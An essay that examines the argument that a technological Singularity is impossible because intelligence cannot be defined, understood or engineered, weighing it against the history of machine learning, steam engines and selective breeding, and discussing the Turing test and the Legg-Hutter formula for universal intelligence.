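# Is a technological Singularity impossible because intelligence cannot be defined, understood or engineered?

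## What is claimed when a Singularity is called impossible?

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change beyond human prediction or control. Most writers imagine it happening through an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine good enough at engineering to design a better one, that machine designs one better still, and the process continues without human engineers. Some writers expect a Singularity within decades. Others say it can never happen, often arguing that people cannot define intelligence in terms an engineer could use, do not know how a brain produces it, and cannot build what they can neither define nor understand.

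### The word and the idea

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word to technology. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind, not thinking machines.

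The idea of machines that design better machines came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1962) supposed that people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably build one with that of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good (1965) gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine, now usually called a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than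 people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

Vinge linked the term "Singularity" to machines and considered the arrival of superhuman intellect its essence. He called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed that it might never come. If the critics of machine intelligence were right, or if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and progress would level off, though people would be prosperous.

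The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life for good, and in which most "human" intelligence becomes non-biological as people merge with their machines. *Progress at light speed*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that he expected it around 2045. In his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he explained that the word is a metaphor for people's inability to grasp so large a change, and that he did not expect rates of change to become infinite. The term has since been used even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and added that there was no single tipping point. Nobody can argue that a Singularity is impossible if the word only means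 the fast change already under way. Sceptics are disputing the event that Good and Vinge described.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program, which cannot do algebra. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) describes AGI as a single system that does most or all of the specialised tasks in a coordinated way, and he places the Singularity at the point where such a system exceeds the human level. AGI is thus the last stage before superintelligence, and most arguments against a Singularity are really arguments against AGI.

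### The argument in steps

Writers put the case for impossibility in many ways, but most versions fit this form:

1. A Singularity needs machines at least as intelligent as people.
2. Engineers can build only what they can define or understand. (Call this the blueprint premise.)
3. People can neither define nor understand intelligence well enough to build it. (Call this the ignorance premise.)
4. So engineers cannot build a machine at least as intelligent as people.
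5. So there will be no Singularity.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Step 1 is nearly harmless under the definition of Singularity at the head of this section, but it needs two qualifications. First, Good's definition requires a machine that beats people at everything, but his intelligence explosion depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines. A machine that was superb at that and mediocre at poetry might be enough. Second, Vinge counted other routes to superhuman intelligence: large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected the routes that start from human minds to be easier than AI, because they don't require anyone to work out first what a mind is. The argument in steps 1 to 5 is only about machines, so it leaves those routes open.

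The word "or" in the blueprint premise matters more. If either a definition or an understanding is enough to build with, the sceptic has to show that people lack both, which is why the ignorance premise contains the word "neither". A sceptic could strengthen the blueprint premise so that engineers need a definition *and* an understanding. Showing that people lack one of them would then be enough, but the premise would be much harder to believe.

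"Understand" can also shift in meaning, and the sceptic needs one meaning that keeps both premises true. If it means having a full theory of how intelligence works, the ignorance premise is very plausible, since nobody has such a theory, but the blueprint premise becomes doubtful. If it means only knowing how to set up a process that produces intelligence, the blueprint premise is close to a truism, but the ignorance premise becomes doubtful, or at least needs a separate argument.

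Five arguments are meant to support the two premises. The argument from definition concerns one half of the ignorance premise: there is no agreed account of intelligence, or none precise enough to build from. The argument from self-knowledge concerns the other half, understanding. If it succeeds, no mind could ever understand its equal. Arguments from complexity also concern understanding. In some versions, the brain has too much detail to copy. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) argues instead that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons.

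The remaining two arguments are replies to an obvious objection to the blueprint premise, that a machine might acquire abilities its makers do not understand. One is a claimed proof that no feasible process can learn human-like intelligence from data. The other is that natural selection needed so much time and luck to produce human intelligence that no engineer could repeat the feat. Sceptics use this second argument because natural selection produced that intelligence without any understanding, which looks like a plain counterexample to the premise.

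### Four strengths of "impossible"

The conclusion of an argument like this is only as strong as the weakest "cannot" it depends on, and people use that word in at least four senses.

Something is logically impossible if supposing it leads to a contradiction. The standard example in computing is the halting problem. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always reports correctly whether that program will eventually stop or run forever on that input. Then a programmer can write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D then runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H reports about D is false, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct. So H cannot exist, however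 powerful the computer or skilled the programmer.

Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature. The usual example is a perpetual motion machine, which does work forever without a source of energy. Such a machine would violate the conservation of energy, although its description contains no contradiction.

A task can also be impossible in practice, because it would need more time, data, measurement or material than anyone could ever have. For example, there are about 7 × 10^79 round trips through 60 cities, and a computer that listed a billion billion of them a second would need more than 10^44 times the present age of the universe to list them all. Often, though, only one method of doing a task is impossible in practice. The *shortest* round trip through 60 cities can't be found by listing every trip, but good methods can find it because they skip nearly all of the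 routes.

Finally, something may be impossible with present methods. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, nobody had a general way to compute the path of a body under a constantly changing force. A physicist of the time could rightly have called the problem hopeless with the mathematics then available.

People usually use "impossible in principle" to mean logically or physically impossible. Sceptics should not all have to prove that much, because permanent impossibility in practice is enough for their conclusion. Nobody will ever list those round trips, and a Singularity that was out of reach in the same way would never happen either. Impossibility by present methods is not enough, because methods change, so any step from it to the stronger claims needs scrutiny. Rapaport distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (no currently known method will do it) from a "Logical Cannot" (there can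 be no such method), and he objects that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical claim but support it with the epistemic one.

Some well-known sceptics do not take that step. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues, much like the argument above, that people have no idea how to begin engineering true AI, "not least because" they understand so little about the brain and their own intelligence. But he concludes that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He describes ignorance at the time of writing and judges that it will last. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, claims even less. It supposes that a Singularity "might one day occur" and argues only that it is a long way off. As the research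 group AI Impacts summarises their case, the software for human-level AI needs a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and the scientific understanding is unlikely to come by 2045. Because some of these routes do not start from a finished science of the brain, the argument does not rest on the strong form of the blueprint premise.

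### Two claims that are easy to confuse with this one

Many people who say that machines will never be intelligent mean that machines will never be conscious or really understand anything. As Floridi reports the argument, whose adherents he calls "AItheists", computers only manipulate symbols by rules, and nothing that only does this can think, know or be conscious. Even if this is right, it does not conflict with Good's definition, which concerns what a machine can do. A machine with no inner life could start an intelligence explosion if it designed better machines. Floridi himself insists that machines outperform people at more and more tasks without thinking, much as a dishwasher outperforms a person at washing dishes. Vinge listed the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose together as sources of doubt about the Singularity, but they doubt different things. In his best-known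 argument, Searle accepts that a program might give all the right answers but denies that it would understand them. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can do something no computer can, which would be a limit on machines' ability.

Other sceptics accept that AGI is possible but deny that it would lead to an explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. A machine equal to a human engineer might improve its own design slowly, or each improvement might require more resources than the one before. These sceptics can reject both the blueprint premise and the ignorance premise and still expect no Singularity.

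### How machine learning works

Whether the blueprint premise is true depends a good deal on what engineers have to know to use machine learning, which produces nearly all current AI. In machine learning, a person supplies examples and a procedure for finding the rule that turns an input into an output, rather than writing the rule down as in ordinary programming.

Estimating the price of a flat from its floor area is a simple example that has all the parts. The engineer picks a form for the rule, say price = w × area, where w is a parameter, a number still to be found. There are two examples to learn from, a flat of 50 square metres that sold for 150 thousand and one of 100 square metres that sold for 300 thousand. If the engineer first guesses w = 2, the rule gives prices of 100 and 200 thousand, which are 50 and 100 thousand too low. The average of the squared errors, in thousands, is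 6,250, and the engineer wants to lower this error score.

The next move is to work out how the score changes as w changes, that is, its slope. At w = 2 the slope is −12,500: a small increase in w lowers the score. So the program adjusts w by the rule

new w = old w − s × slope,

where s is a small step size that the engineer chooses. With s = 0.00002, w goes from 2 to 2.25 and the score drops to about 3,516. Another round takes w to about 2.44 and the score to about 1,978. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and w settles towards 3, which fits both flats exactly. Nobody told the program that flats cost 3 thousand per square metre. The engineer then tries the rule on flats that were not among the examples, because a rule that only reproduces its own examples is useless.

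Large systems work the same way. The rule is usually a neural network, a formula made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds them up and passes on the result. The weights are the parameters. There may be billions of them, and each round adjusts them all a little. In a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error score is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Examples need not come from people. AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, learned board games from the rules alone by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the score.

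The engineer's choices still limit the result. If large flats cost more per square metre than small ones, no value of w will fit, because price = w × area can only describe a straight line. These built-in assumptions are the method's inductive bias, and every learning method has some. But the engineer writes only the form of the rule, the score and the adjustment procedure, not the final parameters. In a network with billions of parameters, the engineer cannot simply read off what they do.

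The idea that a machine might in this way exceed its designer's knowledge predates the technology. The cyberneticist Ashby (1956) argued that a machine which can use information from its own experience may come to show more "design" than its designer put in, since part of the design comes from the environment. Near the start of his 1965 paper, Good states that designers of an ultraintelligent machine "need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", which sounds like the blueprint premise. But a paragraph later he suggests that they might not need a detailed knowledge of meaning, because an artificial neural network with well-chosen settings would largely handle it by learning from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He expected designers to find the right settings by successive approximations, using speculation, theory and experiment.

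## Can something be built before it is defined or understood?

The blueprint premise is often shortened to the claim that people cannot create what they cannot define. "Define" could mean three things here, as leavened bread illustrates. A verbal definition specifies which foods count as bread. An explanatory theory explains that dough rises because yeast feeds on sugars from the flour and gives off carbon dioxide. A test for success only has to distinguish a good loaf from a failed one. Bakers could see whether a loaf had risen, and they made leavened bread for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed, around 1860, that fermentation is the work of living yeast. Even now, no verbal definition has settled whether a crumpet is bread.

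For bread, the premise is false if "define" means giving a verbal definition or a theory, but at least plausible if it means having a test. Intelligence may differ from bread in ways that matter, so each meaning needs to be considered separately for intelligence.

### Searching for what nobody can define

An old argument for the premise comes from Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC. After failing to define virtue, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is, or recognise it even if they come across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, now known as Meno's paradox. People don't need to search for what they already know, and they can't search for what they don't know because they don't know what to look for. By this argument, engineers who can't say what intelligence is would seem unable to search for a way to build it.

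The dialogue also suggests an answer to Meno's paradox, though Plato uses the scene to argue that the soul remembers what it knew before birth. Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy to find the side of a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 feet long. The boy first guesses 4 feet, which gives an area of 16 square feet when he needs 8. Then he guesses 3 feet, which gives 9. After a good deal of prompting he accepts the correct answer, the diagonal of the original square. He did not know this length beforehand, and he couldn't have written it as a fraction, since it is √8 feet. But he knew what area the new square had to have, so he could see that his first two guesses were wrong. The paradox therefore applies only to a searcher who has neither a definition of the answer nor a test for it.

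The British philosopher Peter Geach named the underlying mistake the "Socratic fallacy" in a 1966 commentary on another of Plato's dialogues, the *Euthyphro*. It is the assumption that people who cannot give a general definition of a thing cannot know that anything is an instance of it, so examples cannot help them find out what it is. Scholars dispute whether Socrates himself assumed this, but the assumption is wrong, since most people can recognize a joke even though they would struggle to define "joke".

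Some engineers take the same relaxed view of intelligence. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, grant that AGI is not well defined but say that "we will know it when we see it". Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the word has no single definition and shouldn't have one, because a search engine and a self-driving car need different abilities. He observes that the people who build large AI models work towards well-defined benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a score), and he thinks it doesn't matter to their work whether those benchmarks have anything to do with "intelligence".

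Engineers can train a system to do something they can recognize but haven't defined. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and picked whichever looked more like a backflip. A separate neural network learned to predict those choices, and the robot was trained to increase the score based on its predictions. The robot learned from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, without anyone writing down what a backflip is. If "define" means giving a verbal definition, the premise that something must be defined before it can be built is false.

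### Skills that nobody can write down

The case for needing an explanatory theory is better. It starts from a fact about human skill that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and the curve needed to correct a given lean is only a quarter as sharp at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it still falls off. If much of intelligence is like this, and a program is a list of explicit instructions, then programmers can't write a program for intelligence, because they can't say what they are doing when they use their own.

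The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed this into an attack on early AI, first in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The researchers he criticised wanted to represent knowledge as symbols and thinking as rules for combining them. Dreyfus replied that experts mostly don't follow rules. They size up a situation and respond, against a background of bodily habits, purposes and culture that they have never put into words. He argued that adding more rules would not help. For example, the rule that a driver should keep a certain distance from the car in front has exceptions. If the driver needs a second rule to recognise them, that rule will have exceptions too, so at some point the driver must see what the situation calls for without relying on a rule.

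He was right about the timing. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The more ambitious hopes for rule-based programs also failed.

If Dreyfus and Polanyi are right, nobody can put human skill into a machine by writing it down. The blueprint premise also requires that writing it down be the only way to put it there. Polanyi's own cyclist is a counterexample to the general idea that a skill can be acquired only from a written description, because she learned to ride by practising, without a theory of cycling or anyone giving her the rule.

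Dreyfus saw that AI researchers might try the same thing. He said in 2007 that he figured he had won, because they had given up on rules. But he did not think neural networks would automatically succeed where rules had failed. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Even if they were right about what a network needs, it could have those things without anyone having a theory of intelligence.

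### The child machine and the bitter lesson

Alan Turing had proposed practice instead of rules before Polanyi or Dreyfus wrote any of this. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he estimated how long it would take to program a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty programmers would need fifty years, provided they never had to throw anything away. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing said the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. He had taught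 such a machine a few things himself, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

On this plan the makers must be able to write the child program and judge its work as it learns, but they don't need to understand the adult mind that results. The plan could still fail if a child's brain contains much more than Turing hoped, because somebody would then have to work out what else is in it.

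Nearly seventy years later, Richard Sutton, a founder of the branch of machine learning that uses rewards, reviewed how such bets had turned out. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes the same sequence in one field after another. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes them. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human insight into the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants who used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much more computation and much less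 of that knowledge.

Sutton's conclusion is awkward for the sceptic because he accepts something close to the ignorance premise, yet treats it as a reason to build AI differently rather than a reason it can't be built. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He says they should build only the methods by which a machine can find that complexity.

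Sutton's history overstates his case a little. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still contributing insight, but through the design of the network instead of the program's knowledge. Sutton partly concedes this when he mentions that modern vision systems use convolution, in which the network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Somebody had to realise that a cat is still a cat when it appears in a different part of the image, though that insight is far short of a theory of vision. It seems to me a more serious limitation for the sceptic's opponents that every field on Sutton's list had a clear measure of success, such as whether a chess program won or a speech recogniser got the word right.

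### A believer in AGI who distrusts the method

Some people who fully expect AGI have still disliked the idea of building it without understanding intelligence. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. His *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) lists five popular schemes: running neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, waiting for the internet to become complex enough, feeding a program vast numbers of common-sense facts, copying a brain part by part, and simulating evolution. He thought each scheme appealed to people because it let them believe they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works.

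He did not call the belief false, since he thought that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually succeed, though simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He complained, among other things, that people who lack insight have no more right to expect a particular scheme to succeed than a medieval alchemist had to expect gold from a recipe he could not explain. He also complained that builders who don't understand their machine cannot predict that it will do anything good.

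Yudkowsky was equally critical of the sceptic's inference. He wrote that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, and that people who don't know how intelligence works easily come to think they know it is impossible to understand. The economist Robin Hanson answered that some systems may be a mass of details, with no powerful insight to find. Yudkowsky replied that whether such insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

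Events have favoured the builders Yudkowsky criticised. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that recent AI has advanced because engineers found ways to "grow" it, after attempts to understand intelligence had led to years of dead ends. They still compare the field to alchemy, and still believe that people could understand intelligence in principle and that growing a superintelligence without that understanding would be a terrible idea. They now object to the method on safety grounds, which presupposes that someone could use it to build such a machine.

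In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need the concept of lift. The Montgolfier brothers, however, sent people up in a balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke raised it. This is only one case, and a balloon is much simpler than an aeroplane, but it suggests looking at the history of technology before deciding how much theory inventors need.

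### Engines and sheep before their theories

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi told machine learning's main conference that the field's practice had become a kind of alchemy, with many methods that worked for reasons nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison "insulting" and "wrong", as Synced (2017) reported. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theoretical understanding, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Both men accepted that machine learning's methods worked. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could see why they worked, not mathematics for its own sake.

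The steam engine supports LeCun's claim fairly well. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen installed an engine to pump water from a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. In 1769 James Watt patented a major improvement, which was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Sadi Carnot published the first analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, though he wrongly treated heat as an indestructible fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave the laws of thermodynamics their modern basis in 1850 and 1851, almost 140 years after Newcomen's engine. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), those laws became apparent only after the long experimentation that began with the first engines.

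The ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objects to LeCun's comparison. He told VentureBeat that engineers of that kind built on natural science whose mechanisms people already understood. He has a point about Newcomen's engine. Atmospheric pressure drives its piston, and by 1712 experimenters had known for half a century that this pressure is great. But knowing that is much less than having a theory of how heat becomes work. If a fact like this is all the understanding inventors need, the blueprint premise in its theoretical form is far too strong.

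Selective breeding succeeded with even less understanding. From about 1760, the Leicestershire farmer Robert Bakewell bred sheep that fattened unusually fast. He mated close relatives that had the traits he wanted, and hired out his rams to other farms, where he could compare their offspring. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists took almost no notice until 1900. In between, Charles Darwin, who knew breeders' methods well, tried to explain inheritance by proposing that all parts of the body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Breeders kept improving their animals even though his explanation was wrong.

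In one respect breeding is a closer match to machine learning than the steam engine is. Newcomen decided where each part of his engine went. Bakewell decided only which animals would breed, and he never knew what he was changing inside them, much as an engineer who trains a network does not choose its weights. In another respect it is a worse match, since Bakewell began with a working sheep. His success shows that people can greatly improve a thing without a theory of it. It is weaker evidence that they can produce one from nothing. (Natural selection did not start with sheep, but whether an engineer could match it is a separate matter.)

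In both cases the builders could easily tell whether they were succeeding, while it is unclear what the makers of an AGI would measure, a difference missing from LeCun's list. Newcomen could see at once whether water was coming up the shaft. Engineers could detect even small improvements in an engine by measuring how much water it raised per bushel of coal. In the 1770s John Smeaton changed one part at a time, measured the effect, and built an engine that did about two thirds more work per bushel than the average engine he had surveyed. Bakewell had to wait for his lambs to grow, but then he only needed to look at them and weigh them.

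### Knowing whether it works

The premise is most likely to hold here. Roitblat (2025), its most careful recent defender, argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that researchers need a theory of general intelligence and don't have one. He borrows Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a set of permitted moves and a definite way to check a solution, while an ill-structured problem lacks some of this. Roitblat thinks that creating general intelligence is ill-structured because nobody can measure how close a given machine has come to it.

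Roitblat illustrates the difficulty with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Someone who tries one layout after another gets no hint that they are nearing the answer. The solver has to notice that every domino covers one dark and one light square, while the two missing corners have the same colour. Removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. He suspects that general intelligence will need insights of this kind, with no half-working versions along the way. If so, there would be no partial successes to guide Good's plan of reaching the right design by successive approximations.

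Roitblat also argues that existing tests cannot establish that a machine has general intelligence. A machine with general intelligence would pass them, but so might one that had memorised the answers. People have also usually done the hard part already, by choosing the training data, the form of the network, the problems and the measure of success. The machine only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt", and he thinks a generally intelligent machine would have to eliminate it by framing its own problems.

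Someone does have to supply the items on Roitblat's list, but that does not obviously require a theory. Engineers arrive at many of them by trying several options and keeping the one that scores best. Roitblat is also right about the fallacies, since no test result proves how a machine got its answers. But tests can still rule out rival explanations, as when an examiner who suspects that a student has memorised the answers sets new questions. Roitblat himself asks for experiments that would show whether an ability is general, and those are tests. Moreover, how a machine gets its answers matters to an intelligence explosion only where it affects the results. Roitblat writes that general intelligence "may be achievable" after discoveries that nobody can schedule, so he does not claim that it is impossible.

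In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres raise a related objection. They argue that nobody can properly test a machine for safety if it is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a system with a specific application, such as a car's brakes, because they can list the speeds, loads and road surfaces it must cope with, but nobody can write such a list for a machine with unlimited uses. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

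Gebru and Torres's objection is a strong argument about safety, and it resembles Yudkowsky's, although they and he agree about little else. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) cautions that people mean many different things by AGI, and that critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Some versions of the goal may be specified well enough to test a machine against. But even where the objection succeeds completely, it shows only that nobody could vouch for the machine, which could still work.

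The blueprint premise holds up on only one of the three readings, the test for success, and even then it needs qualifying. People sometimes make things they weren't looking for. In 1856 the chemist William Perkin was trying to make quinine when he produced the first commercially successful synthetic dye. The test also need not measure exactly what the maker wants. Language models can translate, although the error score used to train them measures only how well they predict the next word. So the premise should say roughly that people cannot *reliably* build something unless they can tell better attempts from worse ones, by testing either the thing itself or something closely enough connected with it.

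That is a reasonable principle, but a sceptic who relies on it has to change the ignorance premise from "nobody can define or explain intelligence" to "nobody has, or could ever have, a usable measure of progress towards it". The new premise is at least arguable for general intelligence as a whole. It is much harder to argue for designing better machines, the one skill that an intelligence explosion needs, because engineers can judge a machine's designs by building them and seeing how well they run.

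## Are the existing definitions of intelligence good enough to build to?

Experts have never agreed on what intelligence is. In 1986, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent colleagues for a definition and got different answers. By 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected about seventy definitions. Sceptics cite this disagreement in support of the ignorance premise, but a builder mainly needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, and people can agree on a test without agreeing on a definition. Most definitions proposed for machines are operational, meaning that they specify a test or measurement but don't explain what produces the result. Some would be much more useful to an engineer than others.

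### The Turing test

In his 1950 paper, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Judges hold typed conversations with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell which is which.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews the main criticisms of the Turing test. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a table of prepared conversations. The table would be far too big to build, but it is logically possible, and the machine would pass without any apparent intelligence. Passing is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. It is not necessary either, since an intelligent machine might fail by doing arithmetic too quickly or never making a typing error. Judges are also unreliable. One mistook a human contestant for a machine, explaining that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

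The Turing test is also a problem for engineers because it is pass or fail, so a machine that is slightly better than last year's but still fools nobody gets the same result. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test leaves judges to define intelligence when they have no clear definition themselves. He thinks Turing meant it as a device in a philosophical argument, not as a research goal.

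The computer scientist Matthew Mahoney proposed a graded substitute for the Turing test: measuring how far a program can compress a large body of text. Compressing text well requires predicting what comes next, which takes grammar and some knowledge of the world. In 2007, Legg and Hutter put the best programs at about 1.5 bits per character of English and people at about 1, where lower is better. The error score used to train language models is essentially the same measure. Engineers can therefore use this measure as a substitute, although a program that predicts text very well might still be poor at other things.

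### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. They summarised the definitions they had collected as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed that summary mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the coins land, and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

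Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
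- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the result.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

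In easy cases the formula ranks agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions led to rewards scores higher because it can make some progress in almost any environment.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for the rules of chess could describe chess in a few bits. Anyone calculating K therefore has to choose a reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. A toy case with two agents and three environments shows why the choice matters.

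| Environment | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | K (and weight) on machine 1 | K (and weight) on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 2 (1/4) | 1 (1/2) |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 3 (1/8) | 4 (1/16) |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 5 (1/32) | 5 (1/32) |

On machine 1, agent A totals 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Agent B totals 0.5 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/32 = 0.281, so B is more intelligent. On machine 2, A totals 0.5 and B totals 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 = 0.344, so A is more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed.

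A standard theorem limits how much K can vary between machines. A program can translate one machine's language into the other's, so switching machines adds at most the length of that translator to K. This fixed addition is negligible relative to a K of millions of bits, but K is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy case, no K changed by more than one bit.

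Legg and Hutter claimed that their measure doesn't depend on any subjective criteria. They also admitted that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can follow, some choice of reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". For example, suppose an environment gives full reward until the agent acts, and no reward ever after. If the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, an agent that always does nothing scores close to the maximum.

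A defender can answer that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. We could require a short translator to some standard computer, but then someone has to choose the standard. The formula is objective in roughly the way that a price index is. Once statisticians have fixed a basket of goods, anyone can calculate inflation, but a different basket might reverse which of two countries has the higher rate. This dependence on the choice of machine undermines the claim to have captured intelligence itself, though an engineer could still use the formula by choosing one machine and keeping to it.

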